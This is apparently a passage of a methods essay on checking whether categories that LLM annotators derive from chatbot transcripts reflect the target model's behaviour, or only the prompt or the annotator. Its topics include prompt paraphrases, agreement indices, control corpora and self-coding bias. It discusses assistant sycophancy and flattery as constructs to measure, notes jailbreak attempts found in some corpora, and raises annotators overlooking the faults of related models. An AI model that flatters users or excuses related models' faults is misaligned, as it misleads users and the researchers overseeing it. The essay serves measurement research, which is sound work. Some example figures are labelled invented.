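| The user hopes that a poem is ready to publish, and the assistant calls it superb. | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The conversations about the war and the function contain the same apology. An annotator model that relied on the phrase "you're right, I apologize" would code both as sycophancy. It might still agree well with human coders on a sample of general chat, where users often push back without giving a reason. But programmers often paste error messages into their conversations. If researchers used this annotator model to compare a chat assistant with a coding assistant, the coding assistant would look sycophantic for accepting corrections it ought to accept. With separate questions and quotations, the researchers could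 find the error message in the transcript and see why the label was wrong.

The poem is harder to code. The rule returns "no" because nothing in the transcript counts against the praise, but the poem may be terrible. Even a coder with excellent taste could establish only that the assistant was wrong about it. Sycophancy implies that the assistant would have judged the poem differently if the user had not cared, and coders cannot determine that from a single transcript. Researchers could narrow the construct to "giving way without a reason" and rename it to match, or they could resubmit the poem as a stranger's work and see whether the assistant still praises it.

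## Testing whether the prompt produced the categories

Narrowing "sycophancy" to "giving way without a reason" changes what the code covers, so the annotator model should code some transcripts differently. If researchers only reword the old definition, the codes should stay the same, so a change in the results would be worrying.

To decide which kind of change they have made, researchers can ask whether a careful human coder would do anything differently. Nakashima and colleagues, for example, count a taxonomy's purpose and its number of categories and levels as part of the task, so asking for ten groups instead of five is more than a rewording. Here is how the test applies to a prompt about an assistant's values:

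| Change to the prompt | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Count only values the assistant states outright, not those it demonstrates | Fewer codes, all of them among the old ones |
| Ignore ordinary politeness and professionalism | Common service values disappear |
| Replace "identify the values" with "list the values" | No more change than between two runs of one prompt |
| Replace the example categories with different examples | No more change than between two runs of one prompt |
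| Present the transcripts in another order | No more change than between two runs of one prompt |

### Prompts that redefine the construct

Huang and colleagues published the prompts from their study of Claude's values, so readers can compare them. The narrower prompt covered only what the assistant explicitly says about its beliefs, preferences or intentions, while the main prompt also counted values that the assistant merely demonstrated. The conversation about the dessert title therefore yielded four values under the main prompt and "none" under the narrower one. Both answers are correct, because the assistant wrote a shorter title but never said that it cared about brevity or clarity.

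The annotator model also coded the user's side of that conversation, under instructions to count only explicit statements. It returned "clarity, conciseness, efficiency", because the user had complained that the title was too long and hard to read. Counting only explicit statements on both sides therefore gives three values for the user and none for the assistant. The prompts behind the headline results give three for the user and four for the assistant.

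Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter rule for users explains the gap across the whole study, in which human values were missing from 54.9% of conversations and AI values from only 1.4%. The annotator model also listed an average of 4.0 values per conversation for the assistant and 1.48 for the user. The researchers adopted the rule to protect users' privacy, because they didn't want to infer unstated beliefs.

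That is a good reason, but it means the two percentages cannot show that Claude expresses values more often than its users do, or that it brings values to people who arrived with none. The study's list of the most common value pairs has the same problem. The top pair, found in 15.4% of conversations, is a user with no values and an assistant showing "helpfulness". A user who only asks for technical help falls into this pair by rule, because the instructions excluded such requests from the user's values but counted the help among the assistant's. This difference in instructions may also partly explain why Claude's values looked more concentrated on service and competence than its users' values did.

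Another prompt in the study gives a rough idea of how much the wording matters. To classify how Claude responded to users' values, Huang and colleagues asked about values the user "expresses or strongly implies". This wording found human values in 64.3% of conversations, compared with 45.1% under the strict prompt, which shrinks the gap between the assistant and its users from 53.5 percentage points to 34.3. The comparison is imperfect because this was a multiple-choice question and still differed from the one they had asked about the assistant.

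The narrower prompt for the assistant left out implied values and also instructed the annotator model to ignore the politeness and professionalism expected of any assistant. Values such as "intellectual honesty" (2.6%) and "harm prevention" (0.9%) then became prominent, whereas "helpfulness" had led the original list. Because both instructions changed at once, we can't tell how much of the difference came from each. Testing four prompts, one for each combination of the two instructions, would separate their effects. Using the same four on the users' messages would allow a fair comparison between users and the assistant.

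Human reviewers checked the outputs for 80 conversations and found that those from both the main prompt and the narrower one matched human judgment 98.8% of the time. This did not settle which prompt was better, because an annotator model can follow two different definitions equally well. Researchers still have to decide which definition describes the property they want to measure.

Researchers can use a narrower definition to check whether the annotator model follows the definitions it is given. Anything an assistant states outright is also something it expresses, so a prompt that asks only for values stated outright should return a subset of the original codes. It did so in the conversation about foreign-exchange trading and Islamic law, where two of the original four codes remained, "epistemic humility" and "deference to expertise". If the narrower prompt often returned values that the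 broader one had missed, the annotator model would be responding to something other than the definition. Researchers can count such cases across a sample without knowing the right codes for any transcript.

### Rewording the prompt and running it again

Suppose a team has sorted 10,000 transcripts into 12 categories and wants to know how much the categories depend on the wording of its prompt. The team writes five paraphrases that keep the definition, answer format and number of categories, and change only the phrasing and sentence order. Someone who hasn't seen the results then checks that all six versions mean the same thing. "Shows a value" is probably a fair substitute for "demonstrates a value", but "holds a value" is not, because an assistant can write a prayer without holding any religious belief.

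The team should vary the example categories separately, because examples give the annotator model ready-made names. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes a study of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. The researchers identified seven topics by hand, used them and some example codes to guide an automated tool, and grouped the results into seven new topics. This is a sensible way to extend a manual analysis, but the tool's output can't independently confirm the topics it started with. *LLMTaxo* (2025) describes a system for sorting factual claims from social media. Its prompt includes topics from a few annotated claims and an instruction to create a new topic only when no existing one fits. This keeps the list short but gives the choice of examples a lot of influence. The team can run its pipeline with the original examples,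 with different ones and with none. If "flattery" appears only when the prompt lists it, the prompt probably produced the category.

The order of the transcripts matters most when a model builds its list of categories in batches, as TnT-LLM does. The model may give a behavior its own category if it is common in the first batch, but put it in an existing category if it becomes common only later. Shuffling the transcripts before each run would show whether this happens.

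The team should rerun the whole pipeline for each variation, because in a system like Clio a small change in the wording of the summaries can affect every later step. Saving the output of every step also helps. If the categories change when the team regroups the same saved codes, the grouping step is unstable regardless of how the coding prompt is worded.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt. Carmona-Díaz, Jiménez-Leal and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-powered research assistant in the lab*, set their model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero and still saw small differences between runs. So the team needs to know how much the categories vary when the prompt stays the same. It could run each of the six versions five times, for a total of 30 runs. This gives 60 pairs of runs that share a prompt and 375 that don't. If pairs with different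 prompts are about as similar as pairs with the same prompt, the wording has no visible effect. At the price Tamkin and colleagues gave for Clio, 30 runs on 10,000 transcripts would cost about $147.

The following scores are invented. On their scale, 1 means that two runs grouped the transcripts identically, and 0 means that they agreed no more than they would by chance.

| Average score, same prompt | Average score, different prompts | Interpretation |
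|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.79 | The categories are stable, and the wording hardly matters |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | The wording produced part of the structure |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | The categories are unstable whatever the wording |

A team that ran each version only once would see the 0.39 in the last row and blame the prompt.

A gap between the two averages could still be due to chance. The pairs are not independent, because each run appears in 29 of them. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, account for this by leaving out or resampling whole runs when they estimate uncertainty. Another simple method is to randomly reassign the six prompt labels among the 30 runs a few thousand times and count how often the gap is at least as large as the real one.

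### Measuring how far two groupings agree

To fill in such a table, researchers need a way to compare two groupings whose categories may have different names. *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 studies that used language models for thematic analysis and recommends the adjusted Rand index for comparing code assignments across reruns. For each pair of transcripts, the index checks whether two runs agree on putting them in the same group or in different groups, so the names of the groups don't matter.

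Suppose two runs each sort the same 12 transcripts into three groups of four. The table shows how many transcripts each group from the first run shares with each group from the second.

| | Run B, group 1 | Run B, group 2 | Run B, group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, group 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Run A, group 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Run A, group 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Twelve transcripts make 66 pairs. A cell with four transcripts contains six pairs that both runs group together, a cell with three contains three, and a cell with one contains none, for a total of 6 + 3 + 3 = 12. Each run groups 18 pairs together, so run A alone groups six pairs and run B alone groups another six. Both runs separate the remaining 42. The raw Rand index is the share of pairs on which the runs agree, (12 + 42) / 66, or 0.818.

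Much of that agreement would happen by chance. If the runs had nothing to do with each other but kept the same group sizes, we would expect them to put 18 × 18 / 66 = 4.9 pairs together in both and to keep 48 × 48 / 66 = 34.9 pairs apart in both. This gives an expected index of 39.8 / 66, or 0.603. The correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

adjusted Rand index = (raw index − expected index) / (1 − expected index)

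The corrected index here is (0.818 − 0.603) / (1 − 0.603), or 0.54. One group is the same in both runs, and the other two differ by swapping one transcript each, which is a substantial disagreement in such a small dataset. The correction matters even more for long taxonomies. With 100 categories of equal size, two random groupings of a large dataset would have a raw index of about 0.98, because almost every pair of transcripts would be in different categories in both groupings.

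The index penalizes differences in granularity, even harmless ones. If run B had split each of run A's groups into two pairs, the raw index would again be 0.818, but the adjusted index would fall to 0.42. Many researchers would prefer that result to the swapped transcripts because it preserves all of run A's boundaries. When testing the prompt's wording, it is therefore best to fix the number of categories or compare runs at the same level of the hierarchy.

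The standard index also requires each transcript to belong to exactly one group, so it can't directly compare codes like those in the values study, where the annotator model gave an assistant an average of four values per conversation. A researcher could have the model choose one main category for each transcript, or match categories across the runs and calculate kappa separately for each.

### Matching the names is a separate task

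Two runs could have an adjusted Rand index of 1 even if one called a group "flattery" and the other called it "warm encouragement". The groups would contain the same transcripts, but readers would form quite different ideas of the assistant. Two runs can also both report a category called "flattery" but put different transcripts in it. A high index supports the boundaries between the groups, but a claim about flattery also depends on the name.

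To compare names, researchers usually turn them into embeddings, set a minimum similarity, and match each name in one run with at most one name in the other. Bagal and colleagues then calculate what they call theme churn:

theme churn = 1 − 2 × matched themes / (themes in run A + themes in run B)

If two runs each list five themes and two of them match, churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. The result depends heavily on the minimum similarity required for a match. Bagal and colleagues chose 0.82 for their main analysis. For the same set of one model's answers about 100 customer comments, churn was 0.552 at that setting, 0.357 when they lowered the minimum to 0.76, and 0.812 when they raised it to 0.90. A single churn figure is hard to interpret without the matching rule, although the two systems they compared ranked in the same order at every setting.

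One-to-one matching also fails when categories only partly overlap. Yi and colleagues point out that one machine-generated theme may correspond to several human themes, while others have no counterpart. Where both runs covered the same transcripts, the overlap table is a better place to start. In the example above, group 2 in run A corresponds to group 2 in run B, since they share three of their four transcripts. Someone can then read the two names and decide whether they describe the same behavior.

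### How much categories vary in practice

The most recent measurements suggest that rerunning the same prompt can change much of the resulting list. Bagal and colleagues gave eight models 100 customer-support comments and asked three questions, such as what the top five reasons for giving feedback were, requesting ten runs for each model and question. Claude Fable 5 was the most stable of the models that reliably gave valid answers, but its average churn was still 0.616, meaning that roughly two themes in five survived from one run to the next. The ranking in the questions probably increased the churn, because a theme that slips from fifth place to sixth disappears from the list.

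Bagal and colleagues also tried three prompt wordings with Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,000 comments. One was minimal, one told the model to label the comments before grouping them, and one asked for consistency through standard labels, stable boundaries and fixed rules for breaking ties. The last had the lowest average churn, but it was still 0.803. They compared runs only with other runs of the same prompt, so their figures show how much the themes varied within each wording but don't show whether different wordings led to different themes.

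Churn fell to 0.104 when an agent answered from a stored taxonomy in which every comment already had its labels. Freezing a codebook likewise makes counts repeatable in studies of model behavior. But the researchers warn that rebuilding the taxonomy could bring the instability back at an earlier stage. If the prompt influenced the frozen categories, it would influence every later count in the same way, and repeat runs would agree even so.

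Themes can also vary between runs even when agreement scores are high. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) reports an experiment in which three models each analyzed one interview about ketamine art therapy six times. Kappa was above 0.80 for all three models, which researchers usually consider excellent. Yet the six themes counted as Gemini's consensus each appeared in only three to five of its six runs (50% to 83%).

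Some direct evidence on how wording and examples affect open coding comes from small models that are now old. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding*, Parfenova, Marfurt and colleagues (2025) had six open models write codes for passages from interviews and reviews, and scored how close each code was in meaning to one that human coders had agreed on. Adding a single example to the prompt raised Llama 3's score from 0.671 to 0.749. Vicuna's rose from 0.695 to 0.750 with one example, then fell to 0.679 with three. Falcon's score hardly changed. Falcon did best when asked to summarize the sentence as a social scientist would, while Mistral did best with a plain question about the main idea. Because the best wording differed between models, researchers need to repeat a paraphrase test when they change the annotator model.

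For coding with a fixed list of categories, *Introducing HALC* (2025) describes a much larger test, with 864 prompts for one of its two models. Most prompts reached about 75% accuracy against trained human coders, but some did badly. The researchers also repeated 100 of the better prompts 50 times each and found that the more accurate ones varied less. A team that tries only five paraphrases could easily miss the bad prompts. In open coding, it would also struggle to recognize them, because there are no correct answers to score the codes against.

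None of these studies checks whether a complete taxonomy varies more between prompt wordings than between repeat runs of one wording. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) comes close, but it varies the prompts given to the target models. The researchers used six styles of open-ended prompt and split the prompts in each style into two halves. The topics differed between styles but hardly differed between halves of the same style. Mathematics and programming were the most common topics under three of the styles, while prompts written as informative prose produced more medicine and biology. So the prompts researchers write to elicit transcripts can also affect the categories, and rewording the annotator model's instructions won't reveal that effect.

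### Control corpora

A category can appear under every paraphrase of the prompt and still have little to do with the target model's behavior, because all the paraphrases share one research question. Someone who asks in six different ways how an assistant flatters its users may get a "flattery" category six times. A control corpus helps detect this problem by providing transcripts that resemble the real ones but do not contain the behavior. If the pipeline still produces the category from these transcripts, something other than the behavior is responsible.

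Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, used such a corpus for a simpler task. They had language models label each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, as human-written or AI-generated. The true share of AI-generated reviews was zero. Across 20 models and 11 combinations of prompt and settings, the models labeled between 0% and 13% of the reviews as AI-generated.

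The format of the task mattered as much as the wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged none of the reviews when it read them one at a time, under any of eight prompts and settings. When it read the same reviews in batches of ten, it flagged 11% to 13%. Perhaps presenting ten reviews together suggests to a model that some of them are different. Many pipelines have a model read transcripts or summaries in batches, so researchers who use control transcripts should process them in the same batches. Claude Opus 4.7, released two months after Sonnet 4.6, flagged none in either format.

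For sycophancy, a natural control would be conversations in which the user never shows which answer they would like, because an assistant cannot be sycophantic there under the definition in the previous section. Researchers could also edit real transcripts so that the assistant politely keeps to its original answer. This is riskier because traces of sycophancy may remain, and if a language model does the editing, it may introduce other patterns.

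If "flattery" appears in the control corpus anyway, researchers can remove it from the prompt's examples and run the control again. If the category disappears, the example produced it. If it stays, the annotator model may be labeling ordinary courtesy as flattery, or the control may contain some real cases, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out. Categories unrelated to sycophancy should still appear in the control. If they don't, the control differs from the real data in more ways than the researchers intended.

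The rarer a category is, the larger the control corpus has to be. If none of 100 control transcripts is put in the category, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. To rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.04%, which is higher than the frequency of most values in the study of Claude, researchers would need about 7,500 control transcripts with no false alarms.

### Prompts revised until the output looks right

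Researchers rarely use the first prompt they write. *Prompt Engineering for Large Language Model-assisted Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2025) describes refining the model's outputs "until the desired result is achieved". This is fine for fixing a broken output format, but when the desired result is a particular set of categories, the researchers' expectations enter the taxonomy through the choice of prompt. In *Prompt-Hacking*, Kosch (2025) compares this to p-hacking, where a researcher tries different statistical analyses until something looks significant. Kosch concludes that language models are unsuitable for data analysis that demands rigor and impartiality. That goes too far if researchers can test the effect of their prompts, but it is a fair criticism of studies that report only the final prompt.

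The tutorial by Carmona-Díaz and colleagues shows how many decisions can go into a taxonomy even when researchers work carefully. They wanted to classify 3,183 personal goals that people in Colombia had described. Their prompt told GPT-4 to rely only on these goals and ignore existing taxonomies. It also explained that the study was about poverty and progress toward goals, and that differences in the types of goals might explain differences in progress. They included this background because countless taxonomies could fit the same data, so the prompt had to indicate which distinctions were relevant. One of the resulting categories was "Financial Stability and Independence", and they could have tested whether it depended on the background by running the prompt without it. The prompt also specified one category itself, "Not Applicable", for meaningless answers.

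The taxonomy then went through several changes:

| Stage | Categories | What the researchers changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 11 | Nothing yet | |
| After review by three evaluators | 9 | Merged language learning into education and entrepreneurship into careers, and widened housing to "Material Acquisition" | The evaluators found overlaps and uneven levels of detail |
| Before the coding test | 9, plus "Orphans" | Added a place for goals that fit nowhere | To check whether the list was complete |
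| After the coding test | 9, plus "Orphans" | Added detailed classification rules and tightened some definitions | The coders reported ambiguities |

The most common categories in the final results were careers (21.4%), education (18.9%) and material acquisition (18.9%). The researchers had merged or widened all three by hand, so the ranking of people's goals partly reflects decisions about which categories to combine. The changes were reasonable for the study's purpose, and coders could apply the finished list well, with a reliability score of 0.827 on a fresh set of goals.

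In their tutorial, Carmona-Díaz and colleagues recommend changing the prompt and regenerating the categories when a taxonomy has serious faults. For example, they suggest telling the model that language learning, finishing a degree and learning to code belong in a single category. That category will then probably appear in every run, so its stability won't be evidence that the goals naturally group that way. They say that they arrived at their procedure by trial and error and that alternative prompts still need to be compared systematically.

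Researchers can set aside some of the transcripts at the start, revise the prompt as often as they like on the rest, then freeze it and run it once on the transcripts they set aside. This protects against a prompt that suits the peculiarities of one sample, but a category that the researchers have written into the prompt will appear in the held-out transcripts as well. To detect such a category, they need the paraphrases and the control corpus.

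Readers also need a record of the prompt's revisions. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025) reports that its coding prompt went through eight versions, and that the final one included the "Excellent" column of a quality rubric as a check on the codes. A complete record would contain every version, the transcripts the researchers tried it on, the categories it produced and the reason for the next change. The reason is especially important because a note such as "the model didn't find any deception" suggests that the researchers kept revising the prompt until the model did. A note such as "the model ignored the word limit" is harmless. The record should also list any runs the researchers discarded and any categories they merged, renamed or removed by hand.

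Thomas and colleagues provide a template for preregistering the final run. It covers the full prompt, the model's settings, whether the model reads items singly or in batches, what counts as an invalid answer, how often to retry one, and the exact formula for the result. They wrote it for studies with fixed labels, so researchers testing a taxonomy would need to add the number of categories and levels, the example categories, the order of the transcripts, and the rule for matching categories between runs. These researchers should also set in advance the lowest adjusted Rand index between paraphrases at which they will still report the categories as findings.

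## Testing whether the annotator model produced the categories

A category can appear under every rewording of the prompt and still come from the annotator model. If one model writes all 30 taxonomies in a paraphrase test, its tendencies affect every run in the same way, so a high adjusted Rand index between the runs doesn't rule out their influence.

Training can shape an annotator model's categories in several ways. The model may overuse certain abstractions, such as applying "clarity" or "transparency" to any competent reply. Its training data may have included published taxonomies of the subject, and it may sort new material under their headings. When the annotator and target models come from the same developer, they may have been trained toward similar standards for a good reply, and the annotator may miss faults that an outside annotator would notice.

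Human review at the end removes less of this influence than one might expect. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of situation reports such as those of the Red Cross federation IFRC, a model did the open coding and produced 1,360 codes. The instructions and the model's codes set the vocabulary. A limit of 25 clusters then kept the other 357, with 57% of the codes, from reaching review. A model also wrote the definitions and drafted the final merging of clusters, which the author approved. The author therefore chose only from among categories that a model had already named.

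### Claude coding Claude

In the study of Claude's values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the annotator and also wrote the replies in 91% of the conversations in the main sample, so it was mostly labeling its own replies or those of an earlier release. Huang and colleagues think this may have inflated "helpfulness" but may also have helped the annotator recognize the principles behind the replies.

Both ideas predict that Claude will find more helpfulness in Claude's transcripts than another annotator does. To see whether there is any such effect, researchers can have two annotators read transcripts from two target models. These percentages are invented:

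| Annotator | "Helpfulness" in Claude's transcripts | "Helpfulness" in another developer's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 23% | 15% |
| A model from a third developer | 16% | 14% |

Claude finds 8 points more helpfulness in its own transcripts than in the other model's, while the outside annotator finds only 2 points more. The remaining 6 points appear only when Claude annotates its own transcripts. A general tendency to use the label "helpfulness" can't explain them, because it would raise both figures in the top row.

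To learn whether the 6 points reflect bias or insight, people would have to code the disputed transcripts without seeing either annotator's labels. Huang and colleagues' reviewers saw the labels and checked whether they covered the values the reviewers would have named themselves. That check catches obvious errors, but a reader who has just seen "helpfulness" next to a competent reply will rarely object to the label. The reviewers also found it hard to distinguish an assistant's standard helpfulness from cases where it went further, so even blind coders would need a clear rule for when to apply the category.

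Huang and colleagues also support the taxonomy by pointing out that it fits the "helpful, honest, harmless" scheme that guided Claude's training. For example, "accessibility" goes under helpful, "child safety" under harmless and "historical accuracy" under honest. They say this "helps establish that the system is generally behaving as intended."

A match between the taxonomy and the training scheme is weak evidence that the target learned the scheme, because the annotator learned it too. If the target had expressed quite different values, the annotator might still have described them in the scheme's terms. The scheme is also so broad that almost any decent value fits somewhere in it. The taxonomy, with 3,307 labels, is large enough for a reader to find a match for nearly anything. Huang and colleagues report that it has an equivalent for every value in two well-known lists of human values,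 by the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Milton Rokeach, but this doesn't show that Claude was trained on Rokeach's list.

The labels that don't fit the scheme are more informative. The annotator recorded the rare values "sexual exploitation", "dominance" and "amorality", most at around 0.01%, and these led the researchers to possible jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). So Claude could report values in Claude that its training opposes, at least when they were blatant. Milder faults are harder to rule out, because an annotator could label flattery "emotional validation" and readers of the taxonomy wouldn't know.

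### Asking for the categories without the data

A no-data baseline is the most direct test of whether the categories came from the annotator model rather than the transcripts. Researchers give the model the research question, definitions, output format and number of categories, but no transcripts, and ask it to write the taxonomy. They should do this several times, because the list will vary between runs, and then match the resulting categories with those from the real analysis.

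| In the no-data list? | In the taxonomy from transcripts? | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The annotator expected this category, so its appearance is little evidence that the behavior occurs |
| No | Yes | Something in the transcripts probably prompted it |
| Yes | No | The annotator dropped an expectation after reading the transcripts |

A category in the top row may still be correct. Programmers do ask assistants to debug code, for example, even though anyone could guess that without data. But the name's appearance isn't evidence for the category, so researchers must look at the transcripts assigned to it. If 18 of a study's 20 categories are in the no-data list, at most two of the names came from the transcripts, though the counts may still be informative. The test adds very little compute, since these pipelines use most of their compute to read the transcripts.

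To go beyond counting matches, researchers can borrow measures from *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, by Chen, Lotsos and colleagues. The method pools the codebooks of several coders, human or machine, and merges codes that mean the same thing. It merges by label, then has a language model write a definition for each code and merges again by label and definition. Each coder then gets four scores:

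| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | How much of the merged list the coder found |
| Overlap | How much of what the other coders found this coder also found |
| Novelty | How much the coder found that nobody else did |
| Divergence | How far the coder's distribution of codes is from everyone else's |

The calculation gives more weight to codes that several coders wrote, and less to coders who wrote many codes. To take an example without the weights, suppose the merged list has 20 codes and one coder wrote ten of them, including two that no other coder wrote. That coder's coverage is 10/20, or 50%. The other coders wrote 18 codes, including eight of this coder's, so overlap is 8/18, or 44%. Overlap is the better measure for a no-data list because coverage also counts the codes that only that coder wrote.

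Chen and colleagues ran something close to a no-data baseline. Four people and four versions of an open model, Gemma 3, coded 127 messages from an online community of physics teachers and software designers to explain how the community emerged. In one condition, the researchers gave a machine coder the same question but replaced the messages with an irrelevant conversation written by an AI. This coder still had 35.6% coverage and 15.6% overlap, compared with 39.6% overlap when it read the real messages. It therefore reached about two fifths of its normal overlap without relevant data.

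That fraction is only a rough guide to what annotators contribute. Codes about asking questions or giving feedback might fit both the irrelevant conversation and the relevant one. Three of the other coders were also Gemma 3 with different prompts, which probably raised the overlap in both conditions. A list written without any messages might score lower.

The measures have limits. A coder told to write an excessive number of codes reached 78.7% coverage, so a high score can come from verbosity. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro to merge the codes raised coverage and overlap by about 4 to 6 points, although the best and worst coders kept their ranks. High divergence may mean that a coder read the wrong material or noticed something the others missed. Chen and colleagues also point out that the merged list can only be as good as the coders who contributed to it. If every coder has the same bias, they will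 all score well, and none of the four measures will look unusual. Adding human coders helps only if they code before seeing the models' codes.

### Annotators from different developers

Researchers can also repeat the analysis with annotator models from other developers. Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026), in *Who Writes the Codebook?*, gave eight models from five developers the same 15 interviews on each of six workplace themes. Each model wrote a two-level codebook for every theme, with at most six categories and five codes per category.

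The codebooks differed a good deal. GPT-4.1 wrote 15 codes per theme on average and DeepSeek's model wrote 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, protected time and recovery, stress or energy, what drives the workload, and whether it is sustainable overall. GPT-4.1 had three codes, one of which covered fragmented work and task switching. A company using GPT-4.1's codebook couldn't report how often employees mentioned recovery time, and one using Opus's would have no separate figure for task switching. The models also differed in which codes they marked as having levels that could be ranked from low to high. For employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 of its 16 codes this way, and DeepSeek's model marked none of its 27.

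Each model wrote only one codebook per theme, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Bagal and colleagues found that lists of themes changed substantially when one model answered the same question twice. To attribute a difference to the annotator, researchers need several codebooks from each model, and the codebooks must differ more between models than within each model.

The models then coded 13,166 passages, three times with their own codebooks and three times with the one Opus had written. Agreement between a model's own runs averaged 0.76 to 0.92 (Krippendorff's alpha), depending on the model. Agreement between different models using Opus's codebook was only about 0.69. A researcher using a single annotator would have seen only the higher agreement and had no reason to suspect that another model would apply the same definitions differently. The models were no more consistent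 when using their own codebooks than when using Opus's.

The four Anthropic models agreed slightly more with one another (0.71) than the four models from other developers did (0.68). This may not be because they are related, since an Anthropic model had written the codebook and the files identified that model as the author. Tamme and colleagues had no human coding for comparison, so their results show how much the coding depends on the model but not which model was right.

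### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Suppose three annotator models from three developers all produce a category called "overconfidence". If each model has a 10% chance of inventing this category when the behavior is absent, and the models err independently, the chance that all three invent it is 0.1%. But suppose half of each model's inventions come from something all three learned, such as a popular article on the faults of chatbots. Then all three invent the category about 5% of the time, 50 times as often.

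Different models tend to make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on standard tests and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often when the models came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were both accurate. Researchers naturally choose the most accurate models as annotators, so they end up with the models whose remaining errors are most alike.

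*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures as causes. Part of the correlation probably arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. Coding a transcript involves less luck of this kind, so the forecasting figures may overstate how strongly annotator models' errors are correlated.

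Researchers can measure shared errors on their own task if people have coded some of the transcripts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a statistic that suits this, although it applies it to multiple-choice questions. Among the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For example, if at least one of two annotators is wrong on 40 of 200 transcripts, and both assign the same wrong code on 22 of those, the share is 55%. The study also compares each pair's result with how often other models pick the same wrong answer to a question, since models in general tend to pick some of the same wrong answers.

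Comparing annotator models from different developers is therefore more useful when the annotators disagree. If one annotator produces the category "overconfidence" and two others do not, the category depends on the annotator, and researchers should not report it as a finding about the target model until they know why. If all three produce it, researchers have ruled out the peculiarities of one annotator, but not tendencies that all three share.

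### Hiding the target model's identity

An annotator that is told which model produced a transcript may base its codes on prior information about that model instead of on the transcript. Researchers can test this by giving the annotator identical transcripts under different labels, such as "Claude", "ChatGPT" and "an AI assistant". If the codes differ more between labels than between repeat runs with the same label, the label is the cause.

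Huang and colleagues say that their prompts didn't tell the annotator that the assistant was Claude. This is true of the prompts that asked about values, but the prompt for the earlier filter, which removed objective conversations, described the transcript as a conversation between a user and "Claude, an AI assistant". Naming Claude there probably had little effect, because the filter only rated how subjective a task was, though it could have affected which conversations entered the study.

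Removing the model's name may not be enough to blind the annotator. Huang and colleagues admit that Claude is often recognizable anyway, since assistants mention their own names and have characteristic ways of opening, refusing and apologizing. Researchers can test the blinding by having the annotator guess which of several models wrote each transcript. If it guesses no better than chance, the blinding worked. If it is usually right, researchers can remove the giveaways. AdaMAST did this in one experiment, where a model had to judge 150 coding sessions without knowing which of three kinds of feedback the agent had received. The researchers deleted every mention of the feedback's codes, left out the agent's reasoning, and confirmed that none of the telltale terms remained.

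Style is harder to remove than names. A second model could rewrite all the replies in a neutral voice, but for a category such as flattery, tone is part of the behavior, so rewriting would remove what the researchers want to study. In that case it is better to leave the transcripts unchanged, report how often the annotator guessed correctly, and check whether its codes differ between the transcripts it recognized and those it didn't.

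### The same pipeline on different corpora

If an annotator imposes its own categories, it should produce much the same taxonomy from any set of transcripts. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on three collections, asking each time what task the user wanted done. One was a million conversations from Claude.ai, and the others were WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, public datasets of conversations with various chatbots.

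| Collection | Prominent categories |
|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Web and mobile app development (over 10%), followed by writing, research and education (6–10% each) |
| WildChat | Many requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Many attempts to test what a model can do or will refuse, including a large cluster of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content |

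Coding was common in all three collections, at 15% to 25% of conversations. An annotator working from a fixed idea of what people ask chatbots would be unlikely to produce a category for Midjourney prompts in one collection and for abuse in another. The differences also make sense because the collections attract different users. Many people in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for instance, were trying out models. Clio's categories for users' tasks therefore depend on the data.

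This is reassuring about topics, but it doesn't show whether the annotator produced the behavior categories. The comparison of TnT-LLM with clustering suggested that identifying behavior takes more inference than identifying topics, which are apparent in the text. The more an annotator has to infer, the more its habits can shape its descriptions. It could easily detect that one collection is full of Midjourney prompts and still describe every assistant in both collections as helpful, clear and thorough.

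Huang and colleagues provide some evidence by applying the same value prompts to several Claude models. The annotator found "helpfulness" in 24.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10.5% with Claude 3 Opus, so it evidently wasn't attaching the label at a fixed rate. But people used the models for different things, and Opus wrote a great deal of fiction and academic prose. Within software development, the order was reversed, with "helpfulness" at 17.5% for Opus and 9.0% for the main sample. The label thus depends heavily on the task. Since all the targets were Claude models, the comparison can't show whether the annotator has a bias toward Claude in general.

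A stricter version of the test would keep the users' requests the same and change only the target model. Researchers could send the same 1,000 requests to models from four developers and have one annotator write a taxonomy for each set of replies. If all four taxonomies are nearly identical, the models may really behave alike, or the annotator may be applying categories it associates with assistants in general. Adding a deliberately odd target, such as a model instructed to be curt and unhelpful, would help distinguish these explanations. If the annotator still lists "helpfulness" and "professionalism" for that model, its categories do not describe the replies.

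### How AdaMAST builds and checks a taxonomy

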